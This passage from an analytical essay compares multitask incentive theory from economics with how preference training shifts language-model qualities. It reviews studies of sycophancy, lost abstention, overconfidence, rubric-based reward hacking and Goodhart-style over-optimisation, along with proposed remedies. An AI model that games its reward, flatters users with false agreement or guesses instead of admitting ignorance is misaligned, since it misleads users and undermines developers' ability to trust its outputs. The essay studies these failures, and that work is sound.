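This is good evidence that rewarding agreement increases it, but the researchers had searched for values likely to have this effect. Rewarding 20 randomly chosen values increased agreement in some cases and reduced it in others. Some of the rubrics also rewarded agreement almost explicitly. The social harmony rubric, for example, favoured answers that avoid contentious corrections even when the user is wrong about the facts.

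Finished models vary far more than these training runs do. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, including GPT-4o Mini and Claude 4.6 Opus, and found rates of inappropriate agreement from 0.2 to 47.9 percent. Adding a short profile of the user to the prompt, which involves no training, raised the rate for every model, by 7.0 points on average. Developers very likely used some preference training on all 14, so the rates near zero are evidence against the idea that such training inevitably makes a model sycophantic.

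### Neglect, overpayment or manipulation

Of the three readings, excess reward for agreement has the most support, and it also explains why accuracy suffers on only some prompts. When the user is wrong, accuracy falls below the reference model's level only if the extra reward for agreeing exceeds the reward for being right. Training can therefore over-reward agreement on every prompt and still make the model more accurate on most of them. On the remaining prompts, the excess reward leads the model to neglect accuracy, which is another of the three readings, so the two are compatible.

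Manipulation fits a narrower set of cases, in which the rater wants the truth but cannot recognize it. The crowdworkers who judged the hardest misconceptions were in that position, and the answers they saw that agreed with a misconception were the most persuasive of thousands. More time and access to sources should help such raters, but would have less effect on a user who gives a thumbs-up because he enjoys hearing that he is right.

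Neither explanation accounts for the result of the warmth experiment, because no rater judged the answers during training and nothing rewarded agreement. Accuracy fell because it was tied to tone inside the models, and a developer could cause the same loss by rewarding warmth, even if every rater endorsed that reward.

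## Do unrewarded qualities fall or only fail to improve?

A fall in an unrewarded quality does not by itself confirm the multitask account, because training can damage a model in other ways. To tell whether substitution caused the fall, researchers need scores on the same prompts before and after training, a separate measure of the quality, one not used in training, and results at several optimization strengths. In the Gaussian model, a loss caused by substitution is proportional to β, so it disappears as β approaches zero.

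As with length bias, only answers at their natural length show the total loss. Comparing answers of equal length matters most for measures that depend on length, such as measures of variety.

A control run with random rewards would also help. No kind of answer would earn more than another on average, so the ideal trained model would be identical to the reference model. Any quality that fell would have fallen because of the training process, not the reward. None of the studies below meets all of these conditions, but several can rule out some of the explanations.

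### The alignment tax

When OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, scores fell on several standard language tests, including DROP, SQuADv2 (questions about a passage that may not contain the answer) and translation from French. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) called this loss an "alignment tax" and tried two ways of removing it.

The first was a heavier KL penalty, tested on a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Raising the penalty to 100 times its usual weight (lowering β from 50 to 0.5) reduced the reward considerably, but scores on DROP and SQuADv2 never fully recovered. If rewarding helpful answers had crowded out reading skill, the drop in those scores should have shrunk along with the gain in reward.

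The second was to keep training on GPT-3's original data during reinforcement learning, with eight of those examples for every answer the model generated. In the small model, this reversed the losses on both tests and barely reduced the reward. It also reduced the losses in larger models, although InstructGPT still scored lower than GPT-3 on DROP, SQuADv2 and translation.

If the rewarded and unrewarded qualities were substitutes, the second remedy would have given up much of the gain in reward. In the Gaussian model with two attributes, holding the unrewarded one at its old level gives up a share ρ² of that gain, or a quarter at a correlation of −0.5. The remedy lost little reward, which suggests forgetting instead. The KL penalty applied only to answers to customers' prompts, so the model could drift on reading tests without penalty. Some of the loss may also predate preference training,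 because the comparison is with GPT-3 rather than the reference model.

Truthfulness rose after reinforcement learning. On TruthfulQA, an automatic scorer judged 25 percent of the largest GPT-3 model's answers both true and informative, compared with 27 percent for a model trained only on example answers and 75 percent after reinforcement learning. Mixing in GPT-3's original training data lowered the last figure to 69 percent. The theory predicts such a rise for complements, but truthfulness was rewarded here, since the raters had instructions to consider it. InstructGPT also followed instructions in French and answered questions about code, both of which were rare in its training data. These abilities would be a better example of complements, but Ouyang and colleagues give only selected samples.

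Later definitions of the tax do not isolate substitution either. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as a pretrained model's test score minus its score after safety training, which combines the effects of every stage in between. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* proves that strong optimization for one weighting of criteria causes a "capability tax" under another weighting unless both have the same best answers. This tax measures the shortfall from the best achievable result, so it can exist even when training improves on the reference model. Suppose a reference model is equally likely to give any of three answers, with accuracies of 0.4, 0.8 and 0.9, and the reward favours the second. Strong optimization raises average accuracy from 0.7 to 0.8, but the tax is 0.1 because the best answer has an accuracy of 0.9.

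### A fall in one task out of three

Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, measured the loss more carefully in a model with 4 billion weights. He used a form of direct preference optimization that averages over tokens, so that longer answers had no advantage from length alone, and added a term that kept the preferred answers likely. About two-thirds of the training pairs favoured a long analysis of a company's financial filings over a shortened version without the figures and dates. The rest favoured calling the right software tool over the wrong one.

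Yuan ran the training eight times with different random seeds and tested three tasks, each with 160 items. He had fixed the analysis in advance, after two pilot runs, and counted a task as preserved only if its accuracy stayed within 5 points.

| Task | Covered by the preference data? | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract three details from a filing | No | 97.5% | 97.0% |
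| Write a tool call | Yes | 98.8% | 95.2% |
| Assign a question to one of five labels | No | 93.8% | 63.6% |

Only extraction passed. Two of the tasks had no preference data, yet one held up and the other collapsed, so a lack of reward alone does not predict a loss. A bare label differs most from the long answers that training favoured, which suggests that brevity and the rewarded style were substitutes. But Yuan did not measure how similar the formats were, and three tasks are too few to test the idea.

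The loss was also uneven over training. Labelling accuracy had already fallen to 85.2 percent after 20 of the 180 steps. It reached 58.7 percent around the middle of training, when the model often invented labels not on the list, and then recovered slightly. Yuan notes that the early drop may come from starting at a full learning rate, and that identifying the cause of the damage would require a run without the term that protected preferred answers.

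His extraction results show how easily a poor measure can give the appearance of diversion. Partway through training, accuracy was 61.6 percent when scored by exact match, but 98.8 percent when "1" was accepted for "Item 1".

### Confidence and accuracy

A model is well calibrated if 80 percent of the answers it gives with 80 percent confidence are right. Confidence can mean either the probability the model assigns to an answer or a figure it states in words. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that training damages calibration because developers optimize accuracy and generally do not measure calibration. This claim is close to the multitask argument, but supporting it requires evidence that rewarding something other than calibration caused the damage.

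Early evidence suggests that RLHF makes a model's probabilities too extreme, and that developers can undo this. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) reports that a model trained with RLHF looked badly calibrated, but that raising its temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on several tests. This pulls probabilities closer together. With two possible answers, for example, a temperature of 2.5 turns a probability of 97 percent into 80 percent. The same setting worked across the tests, so the model had kept most of its information about which answers were doubtful.

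The training objective can produce this exaggeration even when attributes don't conflict, because strong optimization magnifies a modest preference among raters, as in the earlier example with two answers. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves this for both RLHF and direct preference optimization.

The answer again depends on the baseline. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) compared a model trained with RLHF for three epochs with the instruction-tuned model it started from. Relative to that starting model, calibration failed to improve but did not fall significantly, and further epochs made no difference.

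Calibration is a better candidate for crowding out, because a reward can directly favour high stated confidence. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that reward models gave higher scores to answers that stated high confidence, whatever their quality, and that RLHF tended to make models overstate their confidence. Suppose a model is right 70 percent of the time and says so. If the reward pushes its stated confidence to 90 percent, the model becomes overconfident by 20 points, even though its answers are no worse. If it had started at 50 percent, the same reward would have improved its calibration at first. Raising confidence and improving calibration are therefore complements when a model is underconfident and substitutes when it is already confident enough.

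The paper proposes two remedies. One trains the reward model on answers with explicit confidence scores, and the other adjusts each reward by comparing it with a running average of past rewards.

### Variety of answers

A reward that scores each answer separately cannot reward variety, because variety is a property of a set of answers. Preference training can therefore reduce variety even if raters like varied answers, but it does not have to. For example, if the reference model gives one of two answers 90 percent of the time and raters prefer the rarer one three times in four, training at β = 1 makes the split more even, at 75 and 25 percent. In the Gaussian model, training shifts the average and leaves the spread unchanged.

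Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts. They generated 16 summaries for each of 500 posts, before and after reinforcement learning. After training, the summaries varied substantially less in wording and overall meaning, but they contradicted one another about as often. In a model trained to follow instructions, no measure of variety changed meaningfully. Kirk and colleagues suspect that their measures suit short texts, and warn that RLHF models write longer answers, which can distort the comparison.

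Two further results count against a simple trade-off between reward and variety. A heavier KL penalty, which should have restored the model's original variety, reduced it further and also lowered performance. Best-of-16 selection, which used the same reward model without further training, produced summaries of different posts that were at least as varied in wording and meaning as the reference model's. The training algorithm therefore seems to have caused some of the loss of variety.

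Performance on unfamiliar material appeared to rise. GPT-4 judged the RLHF model better than the reference model at summarizing news articles, which neither had trained on. But in a small check, people preferred each model's summaries to the human-written ones at the same rate, 30 percent.

Studies of checkable rewards report a larger loss of variety. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) found that both imitation and reinforcement learning made a mathematics model's answers less varied, and that reinforcement learning had a much larger effect. The model trained by reinforcement learning also failed every attempt on more problems than the model trained by imitation did.

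But imitation alone can reduce variety before any reward applies. In *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026), the longest-trained of three models did best on its first attempt at a set of mathematics problems, scoring 15.8 percent against 15.2 for a moderately trained one. But its token entropy, which measures how widely it spread probability over possible next words, was 0.024 against 0.184, and it gained less from extra attempts. Someone who compared a model trained by imitation and then reward with the original pretrained model would wrongly attribute any such loss to the reward. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* separates variety in next-word predictions from variety in finished answers and finds that the two training steps affect them differently.

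### Saying "I don't know"

Abstention is the clearest case of a quality that a reward can drive out. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. A correct answer earned 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earned zero, so guessing was never worse than abstaining.

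After training, every model abstained less often on the unanswerable questions in all three test sets. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, abstained on 30 percent of unanswerable word problems before training and 8 percent after.

On a solvable problem, abstaining and answering are perfect substitutes. Suppose a model abstains 30 percent of the time and half of its attempts succeed. At β = 1, the ideal trained model abstains 19 percent of the time. That may be an improvement on problems it can solve. The harm comes when the model also abstains less on questions it cannot answer. If those questions had been in the training set under the same rule, every reply would have earned zero and the ideal model would not have changed its behaviour on them. The single-prompt theory does not cover this spillover.

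Shi and colleagues next replaced 10 percent of the training problems with unanswerable versions and gave a reward of 1 for answering "I don't know" to those. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B, a model without instruction training.

| Test | Ordinary reward | With paid abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Abstains on unanswerable word problems | 1% | 81% |
| Abstains on unanswerable factual questions | 1% | 94% |
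| Accuracy on grade-school mathematics | 90% | 88% |
| Accuracy on 40 competition problems | 55% | 47% |

The smallest model needed more unanswerable problems to learn to abstain. Its average abstention rate on them stayed near 15 percent when they made up 10 percent of the training data and rose to about 90 percent when they made up 30 percent. When they made up 50 percent, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on solvable problems fell from about 55 to 45 percent. This may be crowding out in the opposite direction, but the model also had half as many solvable problems to learn from.

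The rise on factual questions looks like a complementary effect, since training rewarded abstention only in mathematics. However, all five tests of answerable questions were mathematical, so a model that had learned to refuse almost any factual question would have scored just as well on the factual test.

Many evaluations give the same incentive to guess. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* credits Kalai and colleagues (2025) with pointing out that most benchmarks score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer. Human raters can instead reward hedging. Ouyang and colleagues told their raters to reward humility, and suspect this made InstructGPT hedge too much on simple questions.

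### Ruling out other causes

Forgetting, narrow training data and chance can all lower an unrewarded quality. Forgetting tends to appear on prompts unlike those in training, and developers can often reverse it with little loss of reward, as OpenAI did on its reading tests.

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025), models trained by imitation, without any reward, did poorly on decision-making tasks when the instructions changed, largely because their training prompts had never varied. With more varied prompts and worked reasoning, imitation matched or beat reinforcement learning. Shi and colleagues' remedy both rewarded abstention and widened the range of problems, so it cannot separate the effect of the reward from the effect of the data. A run that included the unanswerable problems but gave no reward for any reply to them would separate the two. If abstention still collapsed,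 exposure to those problems alone would not be enough to protect it.

In Yuan's study, labelling accuracy fell in all eight runs, but chance affected how far it fell. Final accuracy ranged from 48.8 to 76.9 percent, so a single run could have been badly misleading about the size of the loss.

The abstention study comes closest to showing diversion through a reward, because its reward rule gives a direct reason for the fall. The warmth study had a better control, a second set of models trained on cold rewrites, but its models learned by imitation rather than from a reward. For comparison, the table also includes two results from earlier sections.

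| Quality | Direction | Size | Was substitution shown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and translation (Ouyang and colleagues) | Fell | Original training data reversed most of it | No, forgetting fits better |
| Truthful and informative answers (Ouyang and colleagues) | Rose | 27% → 75% | No, and raters partly rewarded truth |
| Choosing a label (Yuan) | Fell | −30.2 points | Only assumed |
| Extracting details (Yuan) | Flat | −0.6 points | No |
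| Calibration of probabilities (*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*) | Fell | One temperature setting largely repaired it | No |
| Calibration after instruction tuning (*On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*) | Flat | No significant change | No |
| Variety of summaries (Kirk and colleagues) | Fell | Clear on two of three measures | Only assumed, and a heavier penalty made it worse |
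| Abstention (Shi and colleagues) | Fell | 30% → 8% in one model | Built into the reward for solvable problems, assumed for unanswerable ones |
| Correctness as human approval rose (Wen and colleagues) | Flat | −1.8 points in one setting | No |
| Accuracy after warmth training (Ibrahim and colleagues) | Fell | 7.4 points more errors | Supported by controls, but without a reward |

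## The remedies economists propose and their counterparts in training

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's work, an employer has four main ways to stop pay for one task from drawing effort away from another. She can make pay depend less on the rewarded task, start paying for the neglected one, forbid activities that compete with it, or give the two tasks to different workers. All four have counterparts in training, and engineers seem to have developed them largely without drawing on the economics. A fifth option, making the worker own the equipment so that he bears the cost of abusing it, has no clear counterpart because a language model owns nothing.

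### Weaker pay

Take the earlier example of two substitute tasks, where C11 and C22 are 1 and C12 is 0.5, and suppose the employer can measure task 1 without error. The formula for the best pay rate then reduces to

α1 = B1 − 0.5·B2

If a unit of either task is worth 1, the best rate is 0.5. If a unit of the unmeasured task is worth 3, the formula gives −0.5, because each extra unit of task 1 adds 1 but reduces task 2 by half a unit, worth 1.5. In that case, the employer should not reward task 1 at all.

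Developers usually weaken the incentive by increasing the KL penalty or by stopping training before the reward has finished rising. Both methods reduce the response to every reward weight, whereas the formula lowers only the weight on the measured task. The difference matters if the neglected quality already earns some reward. Suppose two attributes each have a variance of 1, their correlation is −0.5, and their reward weights are 0.6 and 0.2. At β = 1 in the Gaussian model, attribute 1 rises by 0.5 and attribute 2 falls by 0.1. Halving β halves both changes, so attribute 2 still falls. Halving only the first weight makes attribute 1 rise by 0.2 and attribute 2 rise by 0.05.

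A heavier penalty does not change how much of attribute 2 is lost for each unit of attribute 1 gained, so it should fail if that loss is too large. For example, when the unmeasured task is worth 3, every positive β does harm. If the loss is small enough to be worthwhile, lowering β mainly gives up some of the gain.

In practice the exchange seems to get worse as training goes on. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes the same rise and later fall in real quality that Lambert describes. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports it too, in models of up to 8 billion weights trained on medical and science rubrics. A cheap AI judge supplied the reward, and every 20 steps a stronger judge that cost 20 times as much graded the model on a separate benchmark.

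For the largest model, the stronger judge's medical score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and averaged 28.2 percent over steps 400 to 600, while the weaker judge's score rose to 72 percent. In science, the stronger judge's score fell from a peak of 67.5 percent to about 46 percent. Stopping training at the peak would have avoided both declines, but a developer needs the stronger judge's scores to identify the peak.

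### Paying for the neglected task

A developer who can measure a neglected quality can also reward it, and rubrics let her reward many qualities at once. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, examined what happens to the qualities that a rubric mostly leaves out. They trained a model with 7 billion weights on about 12,500 medical questions and, separately, about 19,800 science questions, each with its own rubric. In some runs a weak AI judge decided which criteria an answer met. Other runs used a much more accurate judge, which agreed with a panel of three frontier models on 92 percent of criteria. The panel later compared the model's answers from before and after training, both with the rubric and without it.

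In the medical run with the accurate judge, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 percent of questions when it used the rubric, but without the rubric it preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 percent. The panel also rated several qualities on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
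| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

Three qualities fell below the reference model's level while the reward rose, as would be expected from diversion. This may be because about 90 percent of the rubrics' weight went to criteria that an answer meets by containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only 8.6 percent went to criteria that forbid something or require the judge to verify a claim. If adding content and avoiding errors were two attributes of equal variance, weights that far apart would reduce error avoidance whenever the correlation between the two was below about −0.1.

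The study does not prove that the weights caused the loss. Mahmoud and colleagues call this part of their evidence correlational and suggest training with different weights as a next step. They ran each setting only once, and the panel consists of AI models. The trained model's answers also became much longer and contained more claims, both true and false, so correctness may have fallen because the answers grew longer. Better measurement did help. In science, overall quality fell by 1.65 points with the weak judge but only 0.31 points with the accurate one.

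The same study shows a limit of early stopping. Mahmoud and colleagues devised a stopping signal that needs no outside judge. The model writes answers with the rubric in view, and they measure how much less probable those answers are for the model without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model learns to satisfy rubrics without seeing them. This signal closely followed the panel's rubric scores and peaked within 100 steps of them. But the panel was applying the same rubrics, so the signal cannot detect a loss in qualities the rubrics leave out. In the runs with the accurate judge, the signal kept improving almost to the end of training, although the panel preferred the original model when it judged without the rubric.

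Even a quality that the rubric covers can decline. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, found that as the total rubric score rises, the scores for some of its dimensions systematically fall. They propose making a model's answers compete within each dimension, so that no single dimension dominates. This resembles Holmström's advice to pay the same rate for quality as for quantity. In the Gaussian model, rewarding two attributes equally raises both if their variances are equal, however close their correlation is to −1. With three attributes, one can still fall. If accuracy has a correlation of −0.6 with each of the other two, a reward weight of 1 on every attribute changes accuracy by β × (1 − 0.6 − 0.6), a fall of 0.2β.

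According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Reflection trained its model Beam on tasks that required asking a simulated user for missing information, and the model began asking unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations. To correct this, Reflection added one grader that penalized unneeded content and another that penalized withholding an answer. It set each penalty's weight according to how often human labels confirmed the grader's verdict. Holmstrom and Milgrom likewise recommend weaker pay for noisier measures, although their reason is that workers dislike risk. Reflection reports that unnecessary questions became less common but gives no figures.

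For prompts with many instructions, Reflection rewarded an answer only if it satisfied every criterion on a list of about 22. This produced fully correct answers more often than averaging the criteria did. An all-or-nothing reward differs from the constant pay rates in the economic model. It removes any gain from doing better on one criterion at the expense of another, but it gives the model little to learn from if almost every answer fails.

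The right weights can also change during training. Every two weeks, Reflection collected new human ratings of its latest model's answers. Early on, raters' preferences depended most on how fully an answer covered the request. As the model improved, coverage mattered less and staying on topic mattered more. Updating the reward as preferences shift resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy of repeatedly replacing the objective. Human raters preferred Beam to a competing model 56.3 percent of the time, almost exactly the rate Reflection's AI judge had predicted. This agreement shows that the measure of overall preference remained accurate, though some separate qualities may not have improved.

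The multitask model does not explain one successful change to rubric rewards. Yang and colleagues randomly dropped 30 to 50 percent of each rubric's criteria at every training step. In science, the largest model's average late score rose from 50.4 to 57.4 percent, and late scores improved in 11 of 12 comparisons across models and subjects. Dropping criteria at random leaves the average rewards for the criteria in the same proportions. A worker who dislikes risk might respond to the added uncertainty, but risk aversion plays no part in training. Yang and colleagues suspect that the changing reward discourages answers that depend on a single criterion, though they offer this only as intuition.

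### Limits on competing activities

An employer who cannot measure good work may still be able to forbid what distracts from it. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's example, a complete ban on personal telephone calls is easier to enforce than a rule limiting them to 2 percent of working hours. In their model, the worker spends time on a personal activity until another hour of it is worth no more to him than his pay for an hour of work. The employer should permit the activity only if its total value to the worker exceeds the value of the work it displaces.

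Suppose an hour of work is worth 1 to the employer, and t hours of a personal activity are worth 2√t to the worker. At a pay rate of α, he spends 1/α² hours on the activity. If α is 0.4, he spends 6.25 hours on it. Those hours are worth 5 to him but would be worth 6.25 to the employer if he worked instead, so she should ban the activity. If α is 0.8, he spends only about 1.6 hours on it, which are worth 2.5 to him and would be worth about 1.6 to the employer, so she should allow it.

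When performance is harder to measure, pay should depend on it less, which in turn calls for stricter rules. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why a salesperson on commission should have more freedom during business hours than a bureaucrat on a fixed wage. Whether the employer should ban an activity depends more on how much excess attention workers give it than on its value.

The counterpart in training to a ban on competing tasks is a cap on an attribute that competes with the neglected one, such as length or the number of lists. Unlike a reward for accuracy, a cap requires measuring only the attribute that is easy to observe. According to the theory, it should fail when the two attributes are complements, because capping length then also removes information. It may also fail if training can shift to another attribute that is easy to increase. In the economic model, all the time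 freed by a ban goes to the main job, but nothing guarantees that a model forbidden to use headings will become more accurate instead of using more bold text.

Developers have also used constraints that hold a learned reward at a chosen level. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes an early version by Moskovitz and colleagues (2023). The developer first finds, for each reward model, the score above which answers stop improving. Training then raises the reward only to that point, adjusting the weight on each constraint as it goes. Finding the point requires a trustworthy measure of quality, as early stopping does.

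Newer versions set minimum levels instead. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) studies a setup in which training maximizes one main reward while keeping other preference dimensions above set thresholds. In economic terms, a threshold acts as an incentive for the neglected task, and the strength of that incentive adjusts until the model meets the threshold. Shapira and colleagues' minimal penalty on agreement works similarly, because it holds sycophancy at the reference model's level. A model can still manipulate the measure a threshold relies on. If hurried raters judge accuracy, for example, the model can meet the minimum by sounding accurate.

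Recent recipes tend to discourage length with a penalty instead of a strict cap. Reflection subtracted a length penalty from Beam's reward for conversational answers, and *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), on the model of the same name, describes building one into the AI judge that compares answers that have no checkable result. Both penalties apply where quality is hard to measure, as economists recommend, though Reflection's own reason was simply that its reward model scored longer responses higher.

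### Separate jobs

Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider an employer who can divide many small tasks between two identical workers. She should assign each task to only one of them. One worker should get the tasks that are hardest to measure, with weak incentives and a lighter load, and the other should get the easiest to measure, with strong incentives. The second worker has no poorly measured tasks, so the strong incentives cannot draw effort away from them. The formal proof depends on the workers' dislike of risk, so only the informal argument about diverted effort carries over to language models.

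The equivalent in training is to use separate models or adapters (small sets of added weights) for well measured and poorly measured tasks, then merge them or send each prompt to the right one. Reflection's Beam comes closest. Reflection trained one expert model on work such as mathematics, programming and web search, and another on conversation, safety and knowing when it doesn't have an answer. It then trained a single student model on both kinds of prompt. The student wrote its own answers and learned to match the word probabilities of the expert responsible for that kind of task. For a few kinds, such as following instructions, each expert supervised half of the answers.

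The student kept most of what the experts could do. On SWE-bench Verified, a standard programming test, it scored 81.1, compared with 80.6 for the first expert. On DeepSWE, another programming test, it scored 40.2, compared with the first expert's 43.4. On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, the first expert scored 0.2, the second 10.7 and the student 11.3. Merging worked, but the comparison includes no single model trained directly on both kinds of reward, so it doesn't show that training separate experts was necessary.

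Merging can cause what Reflection calls "split-braining," where the student behaves like one expert or the other depending on how a prompt looks. Reflection tested for this by putting hard reasoning problems into conversational prompts and found no significant loss of reasoning ability. But the models sometimes ignored small changes to a prompt, such as a request for a different output format.

Other developers separate their experts by subject for engineering reasons. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes merging more than ten experts into one model to avoid the losses that often come from averaging models' weights or mixing different kinds of reinforcement learning. The *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) gives the reason closest to the multitask argument, that training on several subjects at once must reconcile updates that may compete. It adds that training on one subject after another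 can make the result depend on the order. *REGEN* (2026) cites lower complexity and greater flexibility.

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, trained one model on mathematics, conversation or both. Mathematics had a checkable reward and conversation had a reward model, except in one mixed run where the reward model scored both. The table shows accuracy on MATH500, a mathematics test, and length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval, both in percent.

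| Training | Mathematics | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics only | 79.8 | 29.9 |
| Conversation only | 79.2 | 61.2 |
| Mixed, reward model for both | 78.6 | 54.0 |
| Mixed, a separate reward for each | 81.0 | 46.5 |
| Mathematics, then conversation | 83.2 | 48.8 |
| Conversation, then mathematics | 80.4 | 52.2 |

Training on either kind of prompt improved both scores, so the two mostly behaved as complements, and there is no economic reason to separate complements. The mixed runs did worse at conversation than training on conversation alone, but only half of their 5,000 prompts were conversational. A run on 3,000 prompts, all conversational, scored 46.4, no better than either mixed run, although it also had fewer training steps.

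The clearest sign of competition is that the conversation score fell from 61.2 to 52.2 when training on mathematics followed training on conversation. Yet the score on a second conversation benchmark, Arena-Hard, rose slightly, from 79.4 to 80.2. When mathematics came first, the later training on conversation raised the conversation score only to 48.8. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) likewise found that adding reward-model training to a model already trained on checkable rewards improved conversation, but by less than reward-model training alone.

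No controlled test of the economists' rule seems to exist. Testing it would require training one model on easily measured tasks and another on poorly measured ones, merging them, and comparing the result with a single model trained on all the tasks with the same data and computing power. The tasks would also have to compete, since separating them should bring no benefit otherwise.

In theory, separation should fail when the competing qualities belong to the same piece of work. Holmstrom and Milgrom warn that a factory may be unable to assign speed to one worker and care to another, because whoever makes the piece can always trade one for the other. Beam's experts handle different kinds of prompt, so the one trained for conversation still has to be pleasant and correct in the same answer. Length, polish and sycophancy pose the same problem, since each may compete with accuracy within an answer.

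## Predictions that separate multitask theory from Goodhart accounts

Many of the losses described so far also fit Goodhart's law. Multitask theory is worth adding only if it predicts results that Goodhart accounts do not, and a fair comparison has to start from the best versions of those accounts.

### Goodhart accounts at their strongest

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which optimizing a measure can break its link with the goal:

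- **Regressional:** The measure equals the goal plus random error. Picking the highest scores partly picks lucky errors, so the goal improves less than the measure does.
- **Extremal:** The measure follows the goal in ordinary cases but not in extreme ones, and optimization leads to extreme cases.
- **Causal:** Someone changes the measure by a route that bypasses the goal, as when a teacher alters pupils' grades.
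- **Adversarial:** Another agent with different aims exploits the measure. One form is the cobra effect, after a story from colonial India in which people bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones.

In regressional Goodhart, if the goal and the measurement error are independent and normally distributed, the share of any gain in the measure that reflects a gain in the goal is, on average, the goal's variance divided by the sum of the two variances. With equal variances, that share is half. The goal still rises on average when the measure does, so this kind of error alone cannot explain a decline in the goal.

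Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found a decline and measured it. A reward model with 6 billion weights stood in for human raters, and its score counted as the true reward. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, which the researchers used to train and check smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion weights. They then optimized a language model against the smaller reward models. The true reward rose, peaked and fell. For best-of-N selection, it followed the formula

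true reward = d × (u − v × d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and u and v are fitted constants. If u is 1 and v is 0.2, for example, the true reward peaks at a KL divergence of 6.25 and is back at its starting level at 25. The researchers chose this formula using values of N up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for N up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, d × (u − v × ln d) fitted better.

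Gao and colleagues attribute the eventual decline mainly to extremal error, because optimization produces answers unlike those the smaller reward model learned from. The constant v shrank as reward models grew, which they interpret as greater robustness. The true reward peaked at nearly the same KL divergence for language models with 1.2 and 6 billion weights. This suggests that the limit came from the reward model rather than the language model, though only two sizes were tested. The true reward was a single number, so the experiment cannot show which qualities of the answers got worse.

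A successor from September 2026 adds the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive that the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√(the smaller of ln M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises √(ln M) by only about 40 percent. They tested how the peak depends on M, using a 70-billion-weight model as the true reward and proxies with up to 4 billion weights, and the formula explained 95 to 99 percent of the variation. It still fitted well when random noise changed a third of the labels. Aouad and colleagues conclude that developers should let K grow only as fast as ln M. They selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a language model, and they too used a single score for true reward.

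Other theoretical work explains when optimization becomes harmful rather than merely inefficient. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that normally distributed errors produce only a weak effect. But if very large errors are common enough compared with very large values of the goal, then among the top-scoring cases, a higher score goes with a lower value of the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends these results to errors that depend on the goal. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove that a sufficiently capable agent maximizing a proxy causes a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true goal. They also prove that, under certain conditions, an agent with limited capabilities and a suitable proxy does better than the status quo.

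*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines hacking without an error term. It calls a pair of rewards hackable if some change in behaviour raises one and lowers the other. Suppose a person wants a robot to clean the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen, and values each room equally. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because the robot earns more by cleaning only the attic than by cleaning the bedroom and kitchen. Adding the bedroom to the reward makes it unhackable, because the robot can then never earn more by cleaning fewer rooms.

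Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, object that this definition is too strict because it makes almost every useful proxy hackable. Their own definition covers proxies that correlate with the true reward under a reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) states it formally, calling such a proxy hackable if optimizing it brings the true reward below the reference policy's level. This resembles diversion, but it concerns total value instead of one unrewarded quality.

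### A broad reading and a narrow one

A broad reading of Goodhart's law covers every case of crowding out. If developers want accuracy and brevity but reward only accuracy, one can call the missing brevity an error in the measure. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model of the cobra effect, the agent's new goal is its old goal plus the measure, which is close to a worker who weighs pay against private costs. Wang and Huang use the name "Goodhart regime" for the shift of effort in their multitask model. This reading is so broad that no experiment could count against it, and it doesn't predict which quality will fall. Manheim and Garrabrant acknowledge that wide use may have made the term ambiguous.

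The predictions below therefore use a narrower account that combines regressional and extremal Goodhart. In this account, rewards fail because they measure their target with error, and serious harm begins once optimization pushes answers beyond the range where that error was small.

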